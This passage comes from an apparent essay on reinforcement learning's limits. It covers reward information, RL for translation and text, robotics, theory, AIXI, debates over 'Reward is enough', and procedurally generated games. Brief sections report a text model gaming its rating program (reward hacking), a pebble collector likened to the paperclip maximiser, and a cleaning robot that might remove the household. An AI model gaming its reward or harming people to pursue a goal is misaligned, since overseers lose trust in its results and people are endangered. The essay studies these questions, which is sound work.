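which comes to about 0.05 bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If somebody has written the answer down and the network trains on predicting it, the ten tokens carry −10 × log₂ 0.6, or about 7.4 bits, roughly 140 times as much. A successful attempt carries 7.4 bits too, since it reveals the same answer, but it happens only once in 165 attempts. Each failure carries about 0.01 bits, because failure was almost certain anyway.

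This comparison leaves out a lot. Most questions have many acceptable answers, which makes success more common, and a score that gives credit for partly correct answers can carry more than one bit. The figures are also upper limits, because a network may learn less than the signal contains. Unlike prediction, reward can be used when no one has written the answer, as long as there is a way to recognise a correct one. The gap also shrinks as the network improves. If the probability of each correct token rose to 0.93, the network would succeed about half the time, and the reward and the written answer would each carry about one bit.

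The gap returns when attempts are longer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made this argument about recent language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He estimated that predicting a token provides at most 16 bits of information early in pretraining and about 3 bits later. A pass-or-fail task provides at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt can take more than 10,000 tokens, or perhaps a million for work that takes a person an hour and a half. Ord concluded that the shift from pretraining to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

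Ord called these figures ceilings and noted that some information is more valuable than other information. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely is. RL had nonetheless greatly improved pretrained models at mathematics and programming by then. Ord's best guess at the reason was that RL teaches narrow skills in depth, while prediction teaches breadth because people have written about everything from Greek philosophy to particle physics. As evidence, he cited DeepMind's Atari agents, for which training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

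If Ord is right about breadth, the inefficiency weakens the case for RL as a route to general intelligence more than the case for RL on any single task. But the Atari result does not always hold, since the multi-task agent of Cabi and colleagues learned faster than single-task agents.

### What RL changed in translation

Even when training started from a pretrained model, it was unclear whether the reward caused the improvement. Choshen and colleagues took a translation system with a BLEU score of 30.31 and trained it further with REINFORCE, using expected BLEU as the reward. The score rose to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

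A constant reward can have an effect because REINFORCE raises the probability of whatever word it draws, and it mostly draws words that are already probable. These changes cancel out when averaged over all possible draws, but any one update is very likely to make an already probable word more probable. Choshen and colleagues suspected that this sharpening accounted for at least part of the improvement, whatever the reward.

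They also simulated the choice of a single word from a vocabulary of 30,715. The best word earned a reward of 2, any other word among the network's ten most probable earned 1, and the rest earned 0. If the best word started in second place, RL moved it to first. If it started third or fourth, it didn't reach first within 100,000 steps, and if it started lower, its probability hardly rose even after a million. In the real translation system, when the correct word wasn't ranked first, it was ranked fourth or lower about half the time. So RL could correct near misses, but many of the system's errors were too large for it to correct.

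Other researchers got better results. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) acknowledged in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that such training was unstable, but they chose the reward and data carefully and got the best published result on a Chinese-to-English test. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) tested the constant reward again in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. When they trained a system further on the kind of text it already knew, RL added only about half a BLEU point, which may explain why a meaningless reward had done as well as a real one. They then adapted a system trained on other texts to TED talk subtitles. Its BLEU score rose from 20.35 to 24.86 with a REINFORCE-style method and to 27.08 with a method that compared five translations of each sentence, while a constant reward added almost nothing.

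The reward therefore does matter when the network still has something to learn from it. But ordinary training on the reference translations reached 29.38, so learning from references still worked better than learning from a reward where references were available. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also agreed with the critics about the starting point, writing that all their methods would fail from scratch because a random policy never produces a translation with a reward above zero.

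### No simulated listener

Researchers could train the hopper in a simulator that needed little compute, but nobody had a comparable program for predicting how a sentence affects a listener. A person could rate each attempt during training instead, but training takes so many attempts that this is very expensive.

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) measured how much training an agent needs to learn to follow simple instructions. The agent moves around a grid of squares containing balls, boxes, keys and doors. It receives an instruction in a small artificial subset of English, such as "put the blue key next to the green ball", and earns a reward only when it completes the whole task. For each task, the paper reports how many RL episodes the agent needed to reach a 99% success rate, and how many demonstrations it needed when it learned by imitating a hand-written program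 instead.

| Task in a single room | RL episodes | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball among grey boxes | 15,900–17,400 | 8,400–12,400 |
| Go to the red ball among objects of any colour | 261,000–334,000 | 50,000–62,000 |
| Go to the object named in the instruction | 903,000–1,114,000 | 149,000–193,000 |
| Put one named object next to another | 2,186,000–2,727,000 | 245,000–323,000 |

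If a person needed ten seconds to judge each episode, the last task would take about 7,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that training with a human teacher would become realistic only if agents learned from at least 1,000 times less data.

The table also shows that much of the training was needed for reasons other than language. Adding objects of any colour to the red-ball task multiplied the number of episodes by about 18, although the instruction stayed the same. Going to a named object takes place in the same kind of room and adds only the need to understand the instruction, which roughly tripled the number again. The agent also chose from only a handful of actions, so the size of a vocabulary cannot explain why it learned so slowly.

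Some of the slowness came from the network's design. In *BabyAI 1.1*, Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) made a few small changes to it that cut the training needed for the last task in the table from 3.0 million episodes to about 1.0 million in their tests. That is a large reduction for such minor changes, but far less than a factor of 1,000.

### No reliable score for good text

A program can calculate BLEU or ROUGE almost instantly, which avoids the cost of human judges. But both measures reward a text for resembling one particular reference, and a good translation may use different words. Training on such a score can raise it without improving the writing. When Ranzato and colleagues trained their headline-writing network to maximise ROUGE, it scored 5.80 on BLEU. A network trained without RL scored 8.16, and one trained to maximise BLEU scored 9.32. According to the survey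 *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Google found in 2016 that RL had improved its translation system's BLEU score but not people's ratings of its translations.

By 2022 larger pretrained networks were available, and Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, compared RL with supervised training, which here means training on example answers, across seven language tasks. In one, GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, had to continue a film review as positively as possible. A second network rated how positive the result was, and this rating served as the reward. To keep the text natural, they subtracted a penalty:

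R′ = R − β × log [ π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ]

Here R is the original reward, π is the network in training, π₀ is a copy of it from before RL, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows when π assigns a high probability to a token that π₀ assigns a low one.

Before training, the reviews scored 0.49 for positivity. PPO raised this to 0.60 with the penalty and to 0.84 without it. But without the penalty, perplexity also rose from about 34 to 42, a sign that the text had become less natural. The network had learned to use wording that the rating program scored highly but that people would be less likely to write, the same kind of exploit as in Irpan's block-stacking example.

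The penalty only helps if the original network is worth staying close to. On three of the seven tasks the network needed supervised training before RL. On two of these, writing a sentence from a given set of words and describing a table, RL without it taught the network to repeat parts of its input.

Supervised training followed by RL, though, beat supervised training alone on six of the seven tasks by automatic measures. On the film reviews, RL with a learned reward outperformed supervised training on five times as much data. Ramamurthy and colleagues also asked people to choose between pairs of sentences, trained a network to predict the choices, and used its predictions as the reward. People preferred the resulting sentences to those from a network trained on a standard automatic score by 682 votes to 587. The margin is small, but the reward was based on human judgements of only 417 pairs.

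### A record of words but not of movements

The difficulties so far explain why networks learned language poorly from reward. Prediction worked so well mainly because people had already written an enormous amount of text. Each page is someone's finished attempt to say something, so a network that learns from it doesn't have to discover by trial and error which strings of words make sense.

GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token of text, mostly from the internet, yet it could translate, do arithmetic and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* compared the computation used to train GPT-3 with an estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. GPT-3 had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days and AlphaGo Zero about 1,860. One petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day by a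 machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. With about twice the computation that RL had used to learn a single board game, prediction had produced a system that could attempt almost any written task.

Branwen connected this with an analogy from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. If intelligence is a cake, learning from unlabelled data is the cake itself, supervised learning is the frosting and RL is the cherry on top. The analogy describes how much each kind of learning contributes, and it fits the calculation above, in which a written answer usually held far more information than a reward. But it isn't evidence, and a small amount of information can matter a great deal if the network learns from it what its users want. Learning by prediction also requires the right data. Gato, an agent that DeepMind trained in 2022 mostly on recordings of control tasks, learned by prediction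 but wrote weak text.

No comparable record exists for movement. People have written a lot about how to tie a shoelace, but hardly anyone has recorded the muscle commands involved. A video shows the motion but not the forces that produced it.

This difference helped end OpenAI's work on robots. In October 2020, a year after presenting the Rubik's cube hand, the company decided to stop its robotics research, which it confirmed in July 2021. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who disbanded the team, explained the decision in an interview whose transcript gwern posted. The team had expected to get very far with RL on data that the robots generated themselves. Zaremba had since come to believe that pretraining gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points", and robotics lacked the data for it. He thought the field could move forward if someone found a natural way to collect a lot of robot data, or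 if researchers built video models as powerful as the text models of the time. Video, however, needed far more computing power, and a very large model might run too slowly to control a robot.

The factor of 100 was a figure of speech, since no one had measured "IQ points" in either kind of system. Zaremba also said he still believed in the team's approach and would probably have continued if OpenAI had been a robotics company. The decision is better evidence of where progress was easiest in 2020 than of what RL could eventually do with robots. OpenAI was not giving up on RL, and in its statement it named RL from human feedback as one of the methods producing faster progress.

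In his October 2021 essay *Just Ask for Generalization*, Eric Jang, then a robotics researcher at Google, proposed a way to apply the lesson from language to robots. He argued that a network generalises well if it absorbs large amounts of varied data, and that RL absorbs data slowly. If a robot has to learn millions of tasks, measuring its success rate on just one of them to within a couple of percentage points can take thousands of trials, and RL needs fresh estimates of the policy's performance at every update. If an expert could supply the right action instead, each example would show directly how to change the network. By Jang's admittedly rough estimate, the extra experience that RL needs grows with the variety of both situations and possible actions.

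Jang's alternative was to train a network to predict many kinds of behaviour, good and bad, and then ask for the good kind. One method he described, the Decision Transformer, trains on recorded attempts, each labelled with the return it earned. When given a high return as the label, the network predicts the actions that would go with it. The label can also be a description in words. Jang noted a similar finding by the developers of AlphaStar, whose StarCraft network did better when it imitated players of every level, with their skill as a label, than when it imitated only experts.

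The open question is whether a network can produce behaviour better than any it has seen. Jang thought it could, and pointed to a system that learned to rank a mediocre agent's attempts and could then recognise better ones. This only partly supports his view, because recognising a better attempt is easier than carrying one out. *Just Ask for Generalization* also does not solve the problem that had stopped Zaremba's team, because its recipe requires a large and varied collection of recorded attempts, and no such collection existed for robots.

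### Which difficulties are specific to language

Most of the difficulties RL had with language also occur elsewhere. In any field, a randomly initialised agent would fail if it had an enormous number of possible actions and was rewarded only for complete success. A robot assembling a clock by trial and error, with no credit for partial progress, has the same problem as the network searching for one ten-token answer. By contrast, agents learned to run because their designers could reward every small gain in speed.

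The lack of a listener and a score is a problem for any task whose success depends on people's reactions or judgement, such as nursing or teaching, even when much of the work is physical. Some language tasks avoid both problems because a program can check the answer to a sum or run a piece of code.

Discrete tokens and the written record are features of language in particular. The discreteness of tokens cannot be decisive, because RL mastered board games, which also have discrete moves. The written record helped prediction but did not make RL worse.

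Unlike running, writing was hard for RL because a random policy almost never earned a reward, a problem that could arise with any task. Prediction succeeded because people had left a huge record of successful attempts, which very few tasks have. The continuous-control argument describes speech as movement, but this doesn't give the agent a starting policy that sometimes succeeds, or a reward that guides it to one in small steps. The argument's premise about training must therefore require one of the two.

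## 2020 to 2021: whether reward is enough in principle

The trouble with language was practical, so a defender of the continuous-control argument can reply that deep RL could still succeed in principle. Mathematical results bear on each part of that reply: what a network can represent, when training works and how much computation a task can require. In 2021 four prominent RL researchers also argued separately that reward could produce general intelligence. Their argument relies on a rich environment and does not need the premise about movement.

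### How large a network must be

The approximation result behind the premise about networks dates from 1989, when George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved versions of it. In exact terms, some network g with a single hidden layer matches a continuous function f to within any tolerance ε above zero:

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every input x in a bounded range

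A hopping policy is continuous if small changes in the 11 observations require only small changes in the torques. Some good policies are discontinuous. For example, a runner heading straight for a tree should swerve left or right, and a slight shift in position can reverse the choice. A continuous network can still match such a policy everywhere except in a thin band of situations around the discontinuity.

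The network may have to be enormous. If we know only that a function of d inputs has s continuous derivatives, the number of weights that standard methods need to approximate it to within a tolerance ε grows roughly as (1/ε)^(d/s). With a tolerance of 0.1 and one derivative, that is about 10¹¹ weights for the hopper's 11 inputs and 10¹⁰⁰ for 100 inputs.

Real policies need far fewer weights because they are much more regular than an arbitrary function. Random search found a hopping policy with only 33 weights. That regularity comes from the task and does not follow from the theorem. The property is also not special to networks, since Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval.

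### Turner's question

In 2020 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, asked a more specific version of the question in *Does there exist an AGI level parameter setting*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Turner asked whether a current deep RL architecture with memory, used as an agent's policy, has any parameter setting that would give the agent "robustly human+" capabilities, and how many parameters the architecture would need for a 50% chance that such a setting exists. The question did not cover whether training would find the setting.

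One reply was a plain yes, because even simple architectures with a memory tape can carry out any computation that a computer can. It also suggested that a random number generator feeding a compiler could theoretically have produced a general intelligence in the 1980s, and that a network's weights could simply store the instructions for building one.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, gave a tentative no. He thought the popular deep RL methods lacked two things that people have. One was foresight, the use of a world model to predict the results of several courses of action and choose among them. The other was a continual search for the model that best explains their sensory input. He pictured a system without these as "operating on instinct". He granted that instinct could be enough for any finite set of tasks and situations, as a giant lookup table could be. He also accepted that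 some parameter setting would make an agent walk to the nearest computer and program a real general intelligence, but had assumed this did not count.

A plain yes to the literal question is hard to dispute. A network with enough memory can carry out a search one step at a time, so Byrnes's objection is better read as a claim about efficiency. *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, an essay on the architecture behind GPT-3, makes that claim directly, arguing that any given architecture can perform some kinds of information processing only at "an exorbitant performance penalty". The essay originally applied this to deep networks in general, but its author narrowed the claim after readers objected. Deep RL can sometimes avoid the penalty for search, because a designer can add the search explicitly. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, already combined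 a network with a program that looked ahead through possible moves.

### When training provably works

Richard Sutton and three colleagues proved in 1999 that policy-gradient training converges if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the critic has a special form that matches the policy. However, the result guarantees only a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The policy that made HalfCheetah slide along on its back may have been close to one.

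A stronger guarantee exists for tables. Alekh Agarwal, Sham Kakade and two colleagues showed in 2019 that training reaches the best possible policy under these conditions:

- The policy stores a separate score for every action in every state.
- Each update follows the exact gradient.
- The starting states cover every situation that matters.

Deep RL meets none of these conditions. A network uses the same weights for many states, so an update that improves one situation can make another worse. The program estimates the gradient from a sample of episodes. The hopper always starts upright and nearly still, so it reaches the states involved in fast hopping only after it has learned to hop.

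Even when the guarantee holds, convergence can be very slow. Suppose that there is one state and two actions, and that the right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0. If the policy chooses the right action with probability p, the slope of the expected reward with respect to that action's score θ is

∂J/∂θ = p × (1 − p)

When p is one in a million, the slope is also about one in a million. With a step size of 1, the policy needs about 500,000 updates before it chooses the right action half the time. Each update uses the exact gradient, so this number doesn't depend on chance.

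Larger networks do not remove the problem. *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe* reports that increasing network size often failed to improve RL agents and sometimes harmed them. A version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, and a standard SAC agent both got worse on some tasks as their networks grew. A larger network can represent any policy that a smaller one of the same design can, so the loss must have come from training. Agents such as Gato did improve with size, but they learned from recordings of experts and so never had to decide when to try something new.

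### How hard the hardest tasks are

In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman coined the term "curse of dimensionality" for the exponential growth in the number of possible situations as a task gains variables. If a program divides each of 20 state variables into ten steps, it has 10²⁰ cells to fill. At a billion cells a second, one pass would take more than 3,000 years.

A cleverer method than a grid cannot always help. Chee-Seng Chow and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1989 that for the hardest tasks with continuous states and actions, the computation that any method needs grows roughly as

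[ 1 / ((1 − γ)² ε) ]^(2n + m)

where n is the number of state variables, m the number of action variables, ε the error that the user will accept and γ the discount factor. For a task with the hopper's 11 state variables and three torques, the exponent is 25. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.1, and leaving out constant factors, the result is 10¹²⁵, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

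The economist John Rust found in 1997 that randomised methods can avoid this growth for a class of tasks with a short list of actions. They can't avoid it for continuous actions in general, because choosing one good action can itself be an arbitrarily difficult search. Continuous control is therefore harder in theory, which is a problem for an argument that treats everything as continuous control.

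These worst-case results cover every smooth task, including ones with no pattern at all. Random search needed only 2 million steps to make the real hopper run. So the bounds refute the claim that deep RL can feasibly solve *any* continuous control task, but they do not show that any task people care about is out of reach. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, connects the large resources that full generality requires with the no-free-lunch theorems, under which no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems. A method succeeds when its built-in assumptions suit the world where it is used, and whether deep RL's assumptions suit the human world is an empirical question.

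Planning is even harder when the agent cannot see the full state. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that some of these planning problems are undecidable when there is no time limit. No program can determine, in every such case, whether a plan exists that reaches the goal with more than a given probability. Discounting makes approximate answers possible, because a planner can ignore rewards that are far enough in the future, but the remaining problem can still be intractable. These theorems rule out a perfect planner, but general intelligence does not require one, since people also plan with partial information and are subject to the same limits.

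### AIXI, an agent without a budget

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000 what an ideal reward-maximiser would do if computation were free. His agent, AIXI, considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards. It discards those that contradict what it has experienced so far and values each policy π by

V(π) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V_q(π)

Here q is one of the remaining programs, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and V_q(π) is the total reward that π would earn if q were the true world. AIXI finds the policy with the highest V, takes its first action and then repeats the calculation. Shorter programs get more weight, which is a mathematical form of preferring simple explanations. A world that takes ten fewer bits to describe gets 1,024 times the weight.

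AIXI needs no training and no prior knowledge of its world, but nobody can build it. It would have to consider infinitely many programs, and no general procedure can identify the ones that will run forever without producing an output. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Its computation per action grows as 2 to the power of the maximum length, so even a limit of 100 bits, far too short for a useful model of the world, would require considering about 10³⁰ programs.

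AIXI's optimality also depends on how it weights the programs. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unfortunate choice of programming language can give so much weight to worlds where exploring is dangerous that AIXI never explores. AIXI does establish that maximising reward across all computable worlds is a coherent aim, but it gives no reason to think that training a network by trial and error comes close to achieving it. Silver and colleagues made a similar distinction in *Reward is enough*, contrasting such universal but incomputable frameworks with RL, which they presented as a practical formulation for an agent in a particular environment.

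### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Their hypothesis is about which abilities an agent needs to pursue even one simple goal well, whereas Sutton's earlier reward hypothesis is about whether rewards can express every goal.

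The main example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger. To do so it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose hiding places, remember them and mislead other squirrels that might steal the store. These abilities aren't rewarded separately, but the world is complicated enough that a squirrel without them would go hungry.

Silver and colleagues extend the idea to an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, invent machines for shaping stones, or found a pebble-collecting company. They conclude that the choice of reward may matter little, because maximizing very different rewards in a rich world would require the same abilities.

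If this is right, it removes a serious obstacle to building a single general agent. Combining all human tasks into one seemed to require a separate reward for each part. On this view, one simple reward covers all of them, and the variety comes from the environment.

The weak point of the hypothesis is that it describes an agent that maximises reward, and training may not produce one. An agent that earned the greatest possible number of pebbles would presumably need remarkable abilities, but real training often stops well short of the maximum. An agent could learn to pick up pebbles on the nearest beach and never discover anything better, much as DDPG learned to stand still and collect the hopper's bonus for staying upright.

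Silver and colleagues address this gap with a separate conjecture that powerful RL agents in complex environments will in practice develop general intelligence. They offer no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency and note that one can construct environments in which learning fails. As evidence, they cite AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames when rewarded only for winning, and other agents that learned to play Atari games and grasp objects. They admit that these settings are far narrower than the natural world. McGill University course slides based on their paper likewise describe most environments in RL research as "definitely NOT rich enough".

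One reason to doubt the conjecture is that reward is a single number and carries little information. Silver and colleagues answer that an agent can also learn from everything it observes. It can predict its future rewards, model the world and watch what others do, then use what it learns to earn more reward. That is a good answer, but it means that reward sets the agent's goal and much of its knowledge comes from other signals.

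"Reward is enough" argues that other learning signals, such as prediction or a fixed dataset, could not be enough alone. Prediction gives an agent no basis for choosing actions. A fixed dataset helps only with problems already largely solved in the data. For example, recordings of squirrels collecting nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

### Language as a means to reward

On this view, language is another way to gain reward. An agent that understands a warning avoids harm, and one that can negotiate obtains more food. Silver and colleagues acknowledge the success of networks that predict text but doubt that prediction covers everything people do with language. For example, a salesperson chooses words for their effect on a customer, and people facing a new disease may need to say things that no existing text contains.

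This explains why a capable agent would find language useful, but not how an agent that can't yet speak would learn it, which was the obstacle for the translation and headline networks. The people around a child speak constantly and respond to its poor attempts, help that those networks lacked. The conjecture allows for such help as part of a rich environment, but in 2021 no trained agent had learned a human language that way.

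### Can one number represent many aims?

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, agree that reward can produce some abilities, including basic language use, but object to the assumption that the reward can be a single number. An intelligent agent has conflicting aims, such as persuading someone today and keeping that person's trust, and they argue that it should receive a separate reward for each aim.

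Part of their case is mathematical. *Reward is enough* suggests combining aims by a weighted sum, but some reasonable compromises can never score highest under any weighting. Suppose a delivery robot has a fast, noisy policy that scores 10 for speed and 0 for quietness, a slow, silent one that scores 0 and 10, and a moderate one that scores 4 and 4. If speed has weight w and quietness has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the extreme policies always scores at least 5, so the moderate one never scores highest, even if the robot's owner likes it best.

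The best reply is that a single number need not be a weighted sum. The designer could reward the smaller of the two scores at the end of the day, which gives 0, 0 and 4. A single number fails to represent the ranking only when the ranking sets strict priorities between quantities that vary continuously. But because the reward comes at the end of the day, the robot learns less from each delivery.

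Vamplew and colleagues also point to animals, which have separate drives for hunger, thirst, pain and company. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours or days. They accept, though, that evolution has one objective, reproductive success. A defender of the hypothesis can therefore argue that a single objective produced the many drives, and that an artificial agent could develop internal rewards in the same way. In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, a summary of their case, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) respond that designers would find it easier to build in several rewards from the start. They may well be right, but this response concedes that one reward could be enough in principle.

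Their remaining objection is that the pebble collector's intelligence would be dangerous, not that it would lack intelligence. The pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI system that pursues a trivial goal at everyone's expense.

### Which goals a reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the premise that every task has a suitable reward. They proved that some simple tasks have none if the reward can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, as is standard in RL. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the agent's position.

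For example, suppose a robot must paint one of two rooms red and the other blue, and either room can be the red one. It earns x_R for painting the first room red or x_B for painting it blue, and y_R or y_B for the second room. The two acceptable results earn x_R + y_B and x_B + y_R, and the two unacceptable ones earn x_R + y_R and x_B + y_B. Both pairs add up to the same total, so if the acceptable results earn equal amounts, at least one unacceptable result must earn at least as much as each acceptable one.

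The robot's designer can fix this by adding one fact to the state, the colour of the first room, so that the reward for the second room can depend on it. In general, though, a reward might have to depend on the whole history, and 20 rooms are enough to produce about a million possible histories. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on full histories are a reasonable target for learning.

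They also developed a method that quickly finds a suitable reward for a small environment or establishes that none exists. In tests on random tasks, mostly with four states and three actions, nearly every setting they tried included some tasks with no suitable reward. More importantly for general intelligence, they found that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so the designer may need to know in advance where the agent will operate.

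*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. No reward of the standard kind makes this the only best policy, because if the mixture is best, always playing any one move must be just as good. The account of social intelligence in *Reward is enough* contains the reply that a predictable player loses to opponents who learn from past rounds, so an agent may have to randomise even though no one rewards randomness directly.

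In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling, John Martin and two colleagues treated a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them. They proved that a standard reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | A goal that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options are comparable | Serving justice and mercy with no way to rank them |
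| Transitivity | Preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into both choices does not change their order | Delivering as much as possible while average emissions stay under a cap |
| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst options is exactly as good as the middle one | Putting safety before speed at any odds |
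| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories shrinks the preference between them by a fixed factor, or leaves it unchanged | Painting two rooms different colours |

The first four conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. They guarantee that a number u can represent how good each history is. The reward for a step could then simply be the amount by which it raises u, but calculating that may require the entire history. The last condition removes the need for memory by guaranteeing that

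u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where t is a step, h is everything after it, and the discount γ may differ from step to step.

Ordinary goals violate these conditions. Engineers, for example, often have to keep an average below a cap. A designer can often approximate such a goal with a reward, for instance by penalizing emissions instead of capping them. The results therefore show that the premise about reward does not hold for every task. They weaken *Reward is enough* less, because it needs only some simple reward that is hard to earn because the environment is complex.

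### Circularity and built-in knowledge

The cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat argued in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* that the hypothesis is almost meaningless because it defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success by reward, and then explains intelligence by the maximisation of reward. He compared this to the doctor in Molière's play who says that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing property.

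The charge of circularity is too strong, because the claim that collecting pebbles would require language or an understanding of tides is not true by definition and could be false. The charge of vagueness is more convincing. *Reward is enough* does not specify how rich the environment or how powerful the agent must be, so its supporters can always blame a failure on a poor environment or a weak agent.

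Roitblat also objected that AlphaZero's designers did the hard work when they gave it the rules, a representation of the board, a list of possible moves and a method for searching through them. It could not have learned Monopoly. In Roitblat's view, reward can only select among actions that already exist. He gave the example of a mouse thrown into a cave, which does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. He thought a general intelligence would have to devise its own way of representing a problem.

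Selection can produce more than this suggests. Designers gave the simulated bodies torques to work with, not a list of gaits. Random variation produced new combinations, and reward reinforced the useful ones. DQN and DDPG also learned from raw images, so their networks had to form their own representations of what was on the screen. A reader commenting on Roitblat's article also replied that brains do start with built-in structure, but that survival and reproduction shaped it. Roitblat is still right that the designers of successful agents did much of the work in advance by turning a problem into observations, actions and a score.

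Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) takes up the 2021 paper's example of a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. The robot might remove the sources of mess, including the pets, the children and their parents. Glukhov argues that someone has to tell it what not to do, because it cannot learn a rule against killing by trial and error. This falls short as an argument about intelligence, since a robot would need considerable ability to defeat a whole household. It is a much better argument against pure trial and error, because some mistakes are too harmful to make even once. Silver and colleagues partly agree, observing that a newborn gazelle may have to flee from a lion before it has had a chance to learn, and that an agent's designer can supply such knowledge.

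Glukhov also argues that people do not behave like reward-maximisers, since the typical innovator gains little or nothing financially and many criminals would earn more from legal work. But reward in RL could also include status or satisfaction. Glukhov anticipates this reply and answers that if the reward can include anything, nobody can identify what a person is maximising. That makes the hypothesis a poor tool for predicting human behaviour, but an engineer does not have this problem, because the engineer chooses the agent's reward.

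In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander asks about the ability to design RL agents, which is missing from the 2021 paper's list. People can do this, so a general intelligence should be able to. A supporter who shows that an agent can learn chess must then show that an agent can design a chess learner, then that an agent can design a designer of chess learners, and so on without end. One could answer that designing agents is useful, so a rich enough world would reward it indirectly. Alexander replies that a clever agent might find a way to earn the reward without designing agents. The same doubt applies to every ability that the pebble collector is supposed to need.

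### Evolution as an example

Evolution is the strongest evidence that maximising something simple can lead to general intelligence, since it favours whatever reproduces and apparently produced human intelligence that way. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward signal, and suggest that trial-and-error learning within a lifetime then turns a baby's brain into an adult's.

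This is good evidence that selection for a simple objective in a rich world can be enough. It is weaker evidence about deep RL, because evolution varied bodies, brains and the learning process itself across enormous populations, rather than training one network with gradients. That process is more like random search than DDPG.

Evolution also used an immense amount of computation. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated that all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ operations. That is roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ times the computation used to train GPT-3, and it excludes what would be needed to simulate the animals' environment. Engineers might need far less, since, unlike evolution, they can aim for intelligence directly. But they might also need more. As Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012, intelligent observers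 will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, however rarely it does so elsewhere.

Learning within one lifetime takes far less experience. A 20-year-old has had less than a two-thousandth of the experience that OpenAI Five accumulated in learning Dota 2. But a child does not start from random weights. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that, if the reward hypothesis holds for people, even the reward signals in their bodies evolved over millions of years. To learn as quickly as a child, an agent would need a substitute for what the child inherits, and trial and error from a random start does not provide one.

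## 2021 to 2026: one agent for many tasks

Researchers have tested whether agents trained on reward can handle tasks they were not trained on, as general intelligence requires. They started modestly, by testing whether an agent that had learned a video game could play new levels of it.

### New levels of the same game

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced ProcGen, a set of 16 simple Atari-style video games. A program generates the levels, varying the layout, the artwork, and where and when things appear. It can produce an almost unlimited number of levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others.

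Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps each on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents with a small training set did much better on the levels they had trained on than on new ones. Most games still had a large gap after training on 500 levels, and closing it took as many as 10,000 levels. A person who has played a few dozen levels of one of these games can usually cope with the next one.

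In another experiment, the agent always met the same levels in the same order, as it would in an Atari game. It moved on when it completed a level and started again when it failed. Agents became competent at the first several levels, but when Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. High scores on Atari could therefore depend heavily on memorised sequences of moves.

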